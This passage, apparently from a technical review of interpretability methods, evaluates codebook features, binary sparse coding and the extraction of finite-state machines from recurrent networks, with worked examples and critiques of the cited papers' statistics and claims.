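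The reversal probably occurs because all the codes share a large component. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is a large component shared by all reviews, and its second is sentiment, which the probe reads. A positive review has the activation (10, 1) and the code (8, 4). Removing the code's direction from the activation leaves (1.6, −3.2), which the probe reads as negative. The code's direction includes some sentiment, so removing enough of it to cancel most of the shared component subtracts too much sentiment. Removing the direction of a negative code, (8, −4), would leave (2.4, 4.8), which is still positive. That could explain why removing other codes left an accuracy of 62%. Codes in this RoBERTa model did point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.751, but Garg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

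The random-direction control is easy to pass. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/768 of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes very little. The comparison with other codes is a harder test. Removing the word's own code did more damage than removing other codes in eight of the nine combinations tested, all except Qwen on news.

However, the edited activation goes only to the probe, not back into the language model. The experiment shows which directions the probe relies on, but the model's own answer might depend on others. Garg, Yu and Sajjad's plain-language summary of the work, *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, goes further and treats the fall in accuracy as proof that the concept was the main trigger for the model's reasoning. The test used for VQLC gives more direct evidence about the model's reasoning because it measures the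 model's own confidence.

### Information that goes around the codes

Besides the codes, CLVQ-VAE's decoder can use the encoder's outputs from before quantisation, through cross-attention. Garg and colleagues want this path to carry low-level detail so that the codes can represent broader distinctions. But the decoder could get the information it needs to predict the later layer from this path, so an accurate prediction is not evidence that the codes contain that information. A log of the codes is also an incomplete record of what the decoder used.

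To measure the effect, Garg and colleagues closed the path and retrained the system for nine combinations of model and task. The main result held for RoBERTa on films, where removing the word's code left the probe with an accuracy of 5.6%, against 5.9% with the path open. For BERT on films, however, accuracy after removal was 75.6% with the path closed and 53.1% with it open, so the probe depended much less on the word's code when all the information had to pass through the codes.

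The open version had the larger effect in seven of the nine combinations, and its codes were less alike in eight. For RoBERTa on films, the average similarity between codes was 0.751 with the path open and 0.924 with it closed. An auditor who wants distinct symbols would therefore choose the open version, while one who wants a complete record would choose the closed one.

### How well people can read the codes

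Four language models rated how well the word lists (or sample sentences) behind each code explained a prediction, on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, a sparse autoencoder 1.80 and clustering 1.68, all below fair.

The better-known figure from this test is CLVQ-VAE's win rate of 66.7%. Garg and colleagues compared the methods' average ratings in pairs and counted how often CLVQ-VAE's was higher. Evenly matched methods would each score 50%, and a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1. The plain-language summary therefore misdescribes the figure when it says that the judges chose CLVQ-VAE two-thirds of the time. The judges agreed strongly on how to rank the methods for toxic comments, but only weakly for films and news.

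Garg and colleagues also showed 14 people word clouds, without the review or its label, and asked them to guess whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative.

 They matched the model's answer 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's clouds and 54% of the time with those from clustering.

The study used only 19 sentences. Because people mostly agreed with each other, their 266 answers provide little more information than 19 independent ones would. A score of 78% corresponds to about 15 of the 19 sentences, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 91%. About half of the model's predictions in the sample were wrong, so people could often recover the model's answer even when it was a mistake. People agreed moderately well about what the word clouds produced by clustering meant, but their guesses of the model's answers were hardly better than chance, so a word list that seems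 clear can still mislead auditors.

### Two misread film reviews

Two examples show how a code might help diagnose an error. In the first, a reviewer praised a film's impersonations, including Lloyd Bridges's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando's godfather, but the model judged the review negative. The word cloud for the most influential word's code included "fake", "parody", "imitation", "lifted" and "ripped". Critics usually use such words to complain that a film is unoriginal, and the model seems to have treated praise for mimicry as the same complaint.

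The second reviewer conceded that a film "isn't so bad" but regretted that it could have been better. The model classified the review as positive, and the code's words were "fine", "enjoyed", "decent", "right" and "good". The model appears to have misclassified faint praise as approval.

In each case, the labels had already revealed the mistake, and the concept only suggests a plausible cause, which Garg and colleagues did not test. Their summary nonetheless says that the concept reveals both. An auditor could test the suggested cause by collecting every review in which the imitation code is the most influential one and checking whether the model errs unusually often on them. The auditor could also replace the code's direction inside the model and see whether the verdict changes.

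Codes can also reflect context. The word "entertainment" received one code in a harsh review and another in an enthusiastic one. Of all the words with the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those with the second came from positive ones. The two codes may distinguish senses of the word, or they may record the model's overall verdict on the review. RoBERTa had already learned to classify these reviews, so by layer 8 the activation of every word may carry that verdict. Such a code would help predict the model's answer but would not explain it.

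VQLC's examples are less conclusive. Qwen classified a report about a quarterly loss at the software company Intuit as business news, but its label was science and technology. The matching code contained stories about profits, takeovers and share prices, which explains the answer well but also suggests that the label is debatable. In another case, Qwen flagged a harmless complaint about a "sidebar from hell" on Wikipedia as toxic. The code's sample sentences mixed insults with ordinary requests from editors, so they did little to explain the error.

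### A codebook for a video model

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu applies the same approach to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the activations of masked parts of a clip. The model produces no pictures or text that would show a person what it has learned. Liu froze it and trained a small projection layer and a codebook of eight entries on activations from 48 clips. The codebook received no labels, so Liu argues that any link between symbols and actions must come from the video model. Giving two activations the same symbol then amounts to a claim that they are similar, which can be tested statistically.

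Liu tested this with pairs of actions, such as archery and bowling, which differ in how people grip an object. Liu labeled each clip with the most common symbol among its 1,568 tokens. Symbol 5 was the most common label for all five actions. Nearly all archery clips and about 90% of bowling clips received it, and the other 10% of bowling clips received symbol 4. Marching differed most from archery, with about 70% of clips labeled symbol 5, 20% symbol 4 and 10% symbol 3.

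Liu reports p-values of about 0.0001 for archery against bowling and below 10⁻¹⁰ for marching against archery. These calculations assume that tokens from the same clip are independent, which they are not, and Liu acknowledges that the real sample size is closer to the nine or ten clips per action. With ten clips per action, neither difference would be statistically significant. Archery and bowling would differ by one clip. Three marching clips would have a symbol other than 5, compared with no archery clips, which gives a p-value of about 0.21 under Fisher's exact test.

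Even if the difference is reliable, the symbols could reflect the scene instead of the grip, because the archery clips were filmed outdoors and the bowling clips indoors. As a control, Liu fed random noise through the system, which shows only that noise produces no pattern. Shuffling the action labels among the clips would test whether the differences could be due to chance, but Liu leaves this for future work. Liu also concedes that a codebook imposes boundaries even on activations that vary smoothly, so separate symbols are not evidence of separate states in the model.

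Collapse occurred here as well, and nearly all the codes fell out of use with the usual settings. Liu obtained a stable codebook only by making the moving averages decay faster and greatly increasing the penalty that keeps encoded activations close to their codes. Even then, only five of the eight codes stayed in use. In CLVQ-VAE, raising the weight of the same penalty from 0.1 to 1 had the opposite effect, cutting perplexity on film reviews from 210 to 24. A setting that prevents collapse in one network may therefore cause it in another, so an auditor has to check for collapse again in each new system.

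## Binary features: removing the strength of a signal

The features of a sparse autoencoder each have a strength, unlike the codes in a codebook, but their labels usually ignore it. People tend to name a feature after the texts where it fires most strongly, and its weak firings can mean something else. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In the top 70% of its range, one feature fires inside the documentation strings of Python code. At lower strengths, it also fires in many kinds of text that aren't code, so the label "Python documentation" would be misleading when the feature fires weakly.

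Feature strengths can carry a lot of information. Suppose an autoencoder has 32,768 features and describes each activation with 32 of them. The choice of features can convey at most 362 bits. Storing the strengths at 8 bits each adds another 256 bits, which a list of feature names leaves out.

Quirke and colleagues therefore tried removing the strengths, so that every feature is either on or off. Monitors that threshold a network's own neurons also use on/off values, but here the features are learned during training.

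### From the top k to 0 or 1

The starting point is a "top-k" autoencoder, which calculates a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Binary sparse coding adds one step:

rebuilt x = W_dec × step(top-k(W_enc x + b_enc)) + b_dec

The step function turns every positive value into 1 and leaves the rest at 0. Suppose k is 2 and the two largest values are 6.0 and 0.3. An ordinary autoencoder adds 6.0d₁ + 0.3d₂ to its constant vector, where d₁ and d₂ are the features' directions. The binary version adds d₁ + d₂, so a feature that barely makes the top k gets the same weight as the strongest one.

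The result resembles the codebook layer of Tamkin and colleagues, which also outputs a sum of k learned vectors. But here the language model stays unchanged, and the weights that detect a feature are separate from those that write its direction.

Training again relies on a straight-through estimator, which here treats the step as a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve σ, during backpropagation. With a temperature of 2, the slope at a value v is

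σ(v/2) × (1 − σ(v/2)) / 2

The slope is 0.125 at v = 0 and 0.023 at v = 6. At a temperature of 1, the slope at v = 6 would be only 0.0025, so strongly active features would hardly learn. The higher temperature made training more stable.

Most of the experiments use a *skip-transcoder* instead of an autoencoder. It predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using the same kind of features plus a linear term, W_skip x. Like the paths around a codebook, this term lets continuous values bypass the binary features, so a list of active features is an incomplete record of what produced the prediction.

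### Readable on average, unreadable where it counts

To measure readability, Quirke and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1, describe each of 400 features from 40 sample texts. The model then used each description to classify 100 new samples, and the feature fired in half of them. In the "detection" test, it judged whether the feature fired anywhere in a text. In the "fuzzing" test, it judged whether the feature fired on a highlighted token. Both tests give an F1 score. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary transcoders' average fuzzing score was at least as high as the continuous transcoders' in every layer tested and for every k.

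The binary versions reconstructed activations less accurately than the non-binary ones, and they raised the model's next-token loss more when they replaced its original MLP blocks. Binary autoencoders also collapsed almost completely when trained with Adam, the usual training algorithm, so Quirke and colleagues had to use another one.

Some binary features also fired very often. In layer 9, the most frequent one fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. The sample texts for one of these frequent features showed no recognisable pattern.

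A plain average of readability scores hides features that fire often but are hard to read. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90. Weighting each score by how often the feature fires gives 0.57, because the unreadable feature accounts for most of the firings. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend this weighting in a 2025 progress report from Google DeepMind. They describe an extreme case in which most features detect particular word pairs and the few others reconstruct the whole activation. The plain average would then be excellent, even though the readable features contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction.

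With frequency weighting, the binary transcoders lost their advantage on SmolLM2-135M and often scored below the continuous ones. Quirke and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend binary sparse coding for most purposes.

Their single run on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, came out differently:

| F1 score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
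| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary version still scores higher after weighting. But half the samples contain a firing, so a judge who always answered "yes" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. Three of the four continuous scores are about that low. The continuous transcoder may have been weak, and one run is not enough to tell.

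Even a perfect score can overstate how well a label fits. One binary feature scored perfectly with a description based on the verb "search". It fired on "search", "looking" and "quest", but stayed off for other uses of these words in the same texts. The test did not detect this because its negative examples were random texts, few of which mention searching. An auditor using this feature to find every mention of a search would miss some.

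### Finding concepts and changing the output

Sparse probing tests whether a classifier can recognise a concept from a few features. Quirke and colleagues ran this test on SmolLM2-135M before and after fine-tuning the transcoders to preserve the model's output. They also tried a "Gumbel" variant that divides the features into k groups and picks the largest in each, much like taking one code from each of k small codebooks.

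| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues write that the binary version was worse before fine-tuning and better after it. But in their figures, it was better in three of the four layers and worse in layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning. Each figure is an average of three runs, and some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, removing the strengths doesn't seem to make concepts harder to find, except perhaps in layer 0.

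A feature's readability was only weakly related to its influence on the model. Quirke and colleagues grouped the features of a binary transcoder in layer 9 by fuzzing score, giving each group about the same total number of firings. They switched off one group at a time and measured the rise in the model's loss. The rise was about the same for nearly all the groups, and larger only for the two with very high scores. An auditor who reads only the well-labelled features would therefore cover some of the most influential ones but miss many others that also affect the output.

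### Penalising the entropy of the bits

The *Binary Autoencoder* of Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, is a separate method, although both papers use the abbreviation BAE. It has no top-k step, so any number of bits can be on at once. Instead, training penalises the bits' entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are, across a batch of 512 activations. If bit i is on for a share pᵢ of the batch, the penalty is proportional to

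H = −sum over bits of pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A bit that is on half the time adds 0.5 to the penalty, one that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07, and one that is on 99% of the time adds 0.01. The published formula omits the second term of a bit's standard entropy, −(1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The penalty pushes bits towards being nearly always off or nearly always on. A second penalty discourages pairs of bits from varying together, because summing the bits' individual entropies overstates the total when bits repeat each other's information.

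This gives an estimate of how much information a whole set of activations contains, which is very hard to calculate from continuous vectors. Cho and colleagues checked it on artificial data in which each vector was the sum of a random subset of r fixed directions. Each direction had an even chance of being included, so the true entropy was r bits. The estimates matched r up to 512, but were clearly too high without the penalties.

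In Llama 3.2-1B, the estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it levelled off later and at a higher value. In prompts that asked for the sentiment of a film review, adding worked examples lowered the entropy at the final token. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples help the model discard information irrelevant to the task.

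An auditor could use the same measure to compare how varied a model's internal states are on two sets of inputs, but not to assess a single input. Cho and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each layer and token position they measured. The estimate covers only the information the autoencoder reconstructs, so a poor reconstruction could make a layer look simpler than it is.

The Binary Autoencoder produced more active features than any other method in four of five tests, but their average readability score was usually lower than that of a top-k autoencoder's features. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, for example, it had 5,464 active features with an average score of 0.382, while the top-k autoencoder had 3,417 with an average of 0.452. Keeping only the Binary Autoencoder's best 3,500 features raised its average to 0.574, but that comparison is unfair because the other methods kept their low-scoring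 features.

Cho and colleagues report that their method avoids features that fire very often, but this may be partly due to how they rank features. Since a bit has no strength, they rank bits by *burstiness*, log₂ |h − p|, where h is the bit's value and p is its average. A bit that is on 1% of the time has a burstiness of about −0.01 when on and −6.6 when off. A bit that is on half the time always has a burstiness of −1. The scoring counts only the ten most bursty bits for each token, so it would seldom count the second bit. If the published frequency counts use the same ranking, they could miss the kind of feature that Quirke and colleagues found.

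Cho and colleagues also offer a way to bring strengths back. "More-bit decoding" combines C bits into one number before rebuilding the activation:

strength = (b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + …) / (2^C − 1)

With three bits, for instance, the bits 1, 0, 1 become 5/7. Using four bits per feature instead of one cut the reconstruction loss in layer 11 from 0.0110 to 0.0066 and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. Cho and colleagues think this is because single bits split a graded property into several features, and decoding with more bits merges them again.

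### Switching the network's own signals to two values

Both methods add a binary description to a network that still computes with continuous numbers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the network itself could work without continuous numbers. They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they pruned the network to the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15, holding every deleted node (a single neuron or channel) at its average value.

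The method then restricts every node in the circuit to two values. For each node, a program tries cutoffs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest observed values. The average of the values below the cutoff becomes the low level, and the average of those above it becomes the high level. For example, if a node takes the values 0, 1, 7 and 8, the halfway cutoff gives levels of 0.5 and 7.5. The program keeps the cutoff that harms performance least. Training then gradually turns the node's response into a step between its two levels.

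Every circuit starts with the same loss, so any rise after binarising shows how much the removed signal strengths mattered. Circuits could still perform many of the tasks, but the results were noisy. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better. Allowing more nonzero weights in a network of fixed size also generally helped, although it made the circuits larger. The networks with the smallest circuits were therefore generally the hardest to binarise, perhaps because a node with few connections has to convey more information through each one.

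Some nodes were hard to binarise even though people could understand them. One took three values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Others had values that increased steadily through the text, which helped the network attend more to recent tokens.

A fault can also lie in a signal's strength. One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, although the nesting is just as deep. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the network would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. A record of on/off states would show when the signal fell below the cutoff, but not the gradual decline that caused the error.

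Gao and colleagues also say that giving two values the same label is justified if swapping one for the other does not affect performance. Their circuits met this standard on some tasks but not all.

### Is the ambiguity only moved?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once stored in weak firings has moved into the very frequent features. If so, ambiguity may be impossible to eliminate, because removing it from one part of the description makes it reappear in another. They say they cannot prove this.

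Some binary features could be frequent and hard to interpret because each represents only part of a quantity. Suppose a network represents a quantity from 0 to 7 along one direction. A continuous feature can represent it by varying in strength, while binary features can add up vectors of lengths 1, 2 and 4, so that 5 is 4 + 1. If all eight values are equally common, each binary feature is on half the time. The shortest is on for 1, 3, 5 and 7, so its sample texts would have nothing obvious in common. Seven features of length 1 that switch on one after another as the quantity rises would be easier to interpret, but up to seven would have to be on at once, which would use up more of the active features the top-k limit allows. Nobody has checked whether the frequent features in SmolLM2 work like this.

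Making the features binary also removes some information from the description. The binary versions reconstruct activations less accurately, so part of the information that the strengths carried is now in the reconstruction error. In a skip-transcoder, some of it may also pass through the linear term.

A direct test of this suspicion would be to train a probe to predict the weak strengths of the continuous features from the frequent binary features. If the frequent features predicted them no better than other binary features do, that would count against the explanation. Repeating the run on SmolLM2-1.7B would also help, because the binary version kept its lead there after weighting.

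The frequent features might also have meanings that the scoring misses. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of ordinary sparse autoencoders that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some record a token's position in a sentence or help control how certain the model's prediction is. Others seem to change meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues used such a pair to steer the model's writing, a judge found 4% of the results unclear when given examples from the same text, and 71% when given examples from other texts. These features would score low on a test that requires one description for all texts.

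Sun and colleagues also removed the directions that the frequent features used and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned very few frequent features, which suggests that the original ones reflect something in the network rather than a by-product of training the autoencoder. However, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent features they studied, and think some may be noisy mixtures. Repeating the removal experiment on a binary transcoder would be informative, because the continuous version had no features this frequent in SmolLM2.

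Part of the problem may come from a single dominant direction in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in some models one direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variation. There are many ways to build that direction from features, and each training run finds a different one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another. Handling the dominant direction separately raised the share of the top 50 features that two runs had in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. If the same change also removed the frequent features from a binary coder, their ambiguity would come from this one direction rather than from neural activations in general.

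The results of penalising frequent features directly are less conclusive. A top-k limit fixes only how many features fire per token, so a few very frequent features can coexist with many rare ones. Smith and colleagues trained continuous autoencoders with an added penalty based on the square of each feature's firing rate. The penalty nearly eliminated the frequent features and slightly reduced accuracy, while weighted readability stayed the same or improved. But splitting a feature that fires on 50% of tokens into ten that each fire on 5% reduces the sum of the squares from 0.25 to 0.025 without making anything clearer, and they acknowledge that this may have happened. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post about the same penalty, suggested that frequent features might together describe a property with several dimensions. Splitting them could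 then raise the scores while making the description less faithful to what the network represents.

Quirke and colleagues suggest combining binary and continuous features, ideally with the data determining how many of each. An auditor could then read the binary features as symbols, but would still have to explain the strengths of the continuous ones.

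## Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks

A list of active features or codes describes a network's state at one step but not the rules that take it from one state to the next. Those rules can be faulty, as when a network fails to track how many brackets are still open. Recurrent networks are a natural place to look for such rules because they process a sequence one step at a time and store all the information they keep from earlier steps in a single vector.

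This vector is the hidden state, h. At each step, the network combines it with the next input x:

h(t + 1) = f(h(t), x(t + 1))

The network applies the same function f at every step. In the simplest networks, f takes a weighted sum of the old state and the input, then applies tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two more elaborate designs, the GRU and the LSTM, add gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. A classifier maps h to an answer, such as "accept" or "reject" for a string of characters.

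A finite-state machine works in the same way, except that its state can take only finitely many values. It has a start state, a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input, and a list of accepting states. A trained network would be equivalent to such a machine if its hidden vectors fell into finitely many groups, and all the vectors in a group led to the same answers for any further input. The *clustering hypothesis* is the assumption that they do. An auditor who finds the groups gets a diagram of the network's behaviour on strings of any length, including untested ones.

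### The classical procedure

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the procedure that most later methods modify:

1. Collect states. Start from the network's initial vector, feed in each possible character, and record the vectors that result. Then do the same from each new vector, taking the shortest strings first.
2. Partition them. Divide each neuron's range into q equal intervals. With N neurons this gives q^N cells, each of which is a candidate state.
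3. Record transitions. If a character takes the network from cell A to cell B, draw an arrow from A to B with that character as its label. When the search reaches a cell it has already visited, it draws the arrow and abandons that path.
4. Resolve conflicts. Two vectors in the same cell may go to different cells after the same character. Omlin and Giles let the first vector to reach a cell determine all its arrows. Another solution, which Marzouk (2020) describes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, is to count the transitions over many strings and keep the most frequent.
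5. Minimise. A standard algorithm merges states that no future input could tell apart, which gives the smallest machine that accepts the same strings.

Suppose a network with one neuron has to accept strings with an even number of 1s. The neuron's activation h starts at 0.4 and is updated to tanh(2h) when the network reads a 0 and to tanh(−2h) when it reads a 1. The network accepts a string if h is positive at the end. Since a 1 flips the sign of h and a 0 keeps it, the network classifies every string correctly. Dividing the range of h into four equal intervals gives cells A (−1 to −0.5), B (−0.5 to 0), C (0 to 0.5) and D (0.5 to 1).

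| Cell | First vector to reach it | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (start) | 0.40 | 0.66, in D | −0.66, in A | Yes |
| D | 0.66 | 0.87, in D | −0.87, in A | Yes |
| A | −0.66 | −0.87, in A | 0.87, in D | No |

The search never reaches B. C and D are both accepting states with the same transitions, so minimisation merges them. Two states remain, one for an even number of 1s and one for an odd number. Reading a 0 keeps the machine in its current state, and reading a 1 switches it to the other.

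Even in this tiny network, the extracted machine depends on where the cells are divided. With a single cut at 0.8 instead, the starting value of 0.4 and the values after one character, 0.66 and −0.66, are all in the lower cell. The search returns to its starting cell and stops, producing a machine with one state that accepts every string. Different values of q can produce different machines, so Omlin and Giles prefer the smallest q whose machine is consistent with the training data.

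### More cells than anyone can search

The networks in Omlin and Giles's tests had eight neurons, so two intervals per neuron give only 256 cells. A network with 32 units and three levels per unit has 3³² cells, or about 1.9 quadrillion, but nearly all of them stay empty. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) compressed the memory of a network that plays the video game Pong into 32 three-level units and found that it used 383 cells.

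Even so, a search can reach far more cells than the machine needs, because a boundary that cuts through a group of similar vectors splits one state into several. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) ran the classical procedure for 1,000 seconds on GRUs that had learned to imitate random ten-state machines. With two intervals per neuron, the smallest of these networks had 2⁵⁰ cells. The search did not finish, and the unfinished machines often had more than 60,000 states. They covered almost no strings of 1,000 characters. On the strings they did cover, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, but Weiss and colleagues note that this could be because almost every vector had its own cell.

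### Clusters, merged states and queries

K-means clustering places cells where the hidden vectors are, instead of using the grid. The auditor must still choose the number of clusters in advance, and too few will merge states that are distinct in the network.

*State merging* needs no such number. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with a tree that has a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings. They merge two states if the network gives both the same answer and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors exceeds 0.99. The threshold is this high because tanh units in trained networks tend to end up close to −1 or 1. If 100 units had exactly these values, two vectors that differed in one unit would have a similarity of 0.98 and stay separate. With a threshold of 0.5, the program merged too much, and a machine for the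 strings ab, abab, ababab and so on accepted only the empty string.

Weiss and colleagues extract a state machine by making a series of queries to the network, using L\*, a learning algorithm from 1987. A *membership query* tests whether the network accepts a given string by running the network on it. In the example with even numbers of 1s, the network accepts the empty string, 0 and 11, and rejects 1 and 10. These answers already suggest two states, because 0 and 11 behave like the empty string and 10 behaves like 1.

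An *equivalence query* is a request to check whether the proposed machine agrees with the network on every string and, if it doesn't, to return a string on which they differ. Testing every string is impossible, so Weiss and colleagues build a second machine by partitioning the network's hidden vectors, starting with a single cell. When the two machines conflict, running the network on the relevant strings shows which machine is wrong. The program then either uses a counterexample to correct the proposed machine or splits a cell that was too coarse. Each split therefore reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. However, the two machines can agree with each other and still both differ from the network.

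A common benchmark is the seven Tomita languages, which use two characters and need machines of at most five states. Merrill and Tsilivis compared k-means with state merging on these, using 300 sample strings. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct machine for all seven in under two seconds each, and went on to harder languages:

| Method | Language | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
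| K-means | Tomita 1 to 6 | 100% |
| K-means | Tomita 7 | 57.35% |
| State merging | Tomita 1 to 6 | 100% |
| State merging | Tomita 7 | 99.62% |
| Queries | Random ten-state machines | 99.8% to 100% |
| Queries | Balanced brackets (GRU) | 99.98% |
| Queries, with counterexamples from random strings | Balanced brackets (GRU) | 87.12% |

The k-means machine for Tomita 7 had one state, so it gave every string the same answer. The rows come from different test strings and networks, but Marzouk directly compared the query method, k-means and the grid and also found the query method the fastest and most accurate. The query method needs a network that the auditor can run on any string, whereas state merging can work from a fixed sample.

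### Errors behind perfect test scores

In the bracket experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on about 44,600 strings of letters and brackets, and it classified all of them correctly. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the proposed machine, up to eight levels, while random strings added only two. The second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, a fault that ordinary testing had missed.

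An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses did worse. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the query method found in 1.6 seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It also accepted "2hs.net" and "5x.nem". In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

The search produced no usable machine for this network. The last complete proposal had 134 states, and its classifications of the training strings were nearly random. The search still exposed the fault, and the failure to find a small machine was also a sign that the network had learned something more complicated than the rule for addresses. Weiss and colleagues often found this in networks with perfect test scores.

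These findings are firmer than an activation monitor's alarms, since each is a string with the network's actual answer. But the program detects only disagreement between the network and a finite-state machine, so someone who knows the intended rule has to recognise that the network should have rejected "25.net".

### Bottlenecks in game-playing networks

A network that plays a game chooses an action at every step, so the corresponding machine attaches an action to each state. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines with *quantised bottleneck networks*. These are autoencoders whose middle layer rounds every unit to −1, 0 or 1. One learns to rebuild the network's memory vectors, and another learns to rebuild the features it computes from the screen. Before rounding, each unit applies

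φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

This function has zero slope at x = 0, which makes the middle level easier to reach than with plain tanh.

Koul and colleagues then insert both autoencoders into the trained network. If the network plays worse, they fine-tune it to match the original's action probabilities. All memory from earlier steps now passes through the bottleneck, so the log of codes is a complete record of the modified network's memory, unlike the log from the codebook transformers. Finally, they record transitions during play and minimise the resulting machine.

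With 16 bottleneck units, the method recovered the known minimal machine for every Tomita language except Tomita 6, for which it found 11 states instead of three. A bottleneck that is too small can make the machine larger. For Tomita 5, the machine had 115 states and 96% accuracy with eight units, compared with four states and 100% accuracy with 16.

For six Atari games, the best-scoring versions gave these results:

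| Game | Original score | Score with bottlenecks | States before minimising | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 |

Koul and colleagues traced the losses in the last two games to rare moments that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the modified network never did, and the game timed out. Ordinary tests also cover rare situations least, so an auditor would have the poorest description of the network when they most needed a good one.

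The small machines seemed easy to interpret. In the Pong machine, each screen symbol always led to the same state, whatever the previous state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the network reacted to the screen and needed no memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one screen symbol, so these networks ignored the screen.

### What minimising the machine had hidden

Danesh and colleagues, who include two of the original team, later found that minimised machines were a poor guide to how such networks make decisions. Very different moments of a game shared a state, and minimisation added decision points that the full machine lacked. In one Boxing network's full machine, each of the 1,274 states had only one successor, whereas all 19 states in the minimised version branched.

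For example, suppose a network always plays up, down, up, stay. Its four states form a chain with no branches. Merging the two "up" states produces one state with two exits, so the machine now appears to use the screen to select "down" or "stay". The records don't contradict this merger, because they contain only the combinations of state and screen that occurred in play.

Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the full machine and collapsed only the stretches without branches. They examined the remaining branching points, deleted branches one at a time, and replayed the game to see whether the score dropped. One Pong machine had a single branching point, which led to three loops. Which loop it entered depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. With only one loop left, the network still scored 21. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could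 delete every branch without lowering the score, leaving a fixed list of actions.

This changes the interpretation of Pong from a network that reacts to the screen to one that could play without it. Records of normal play can't show whether the network relies on the screen or on the time elapsed, because the Atari games were deterministic. The same actions always brought up the same screens in the same order, so either the screen or the time elapsed was enough to determine the next action.

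Deleting a branch also changes the player. If the score stays the same, it doesn't depend on that branch, but the original network may still have used the screen to choose it. The screen or sensor readings mattered more in tasks with random elements. For example, a simulated moon lander kept 184 of its 195 branching points after pruning. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, most of the machine's states were not shared between episodes, and the machine was hard to analyse.

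### Kolen's objection

The idea that an extracted machine may reflect its observer dates back at least to *Fool's Gold* (1993), where Kolen warned that extraction could return illusory finite-state machines and gave two reasons.

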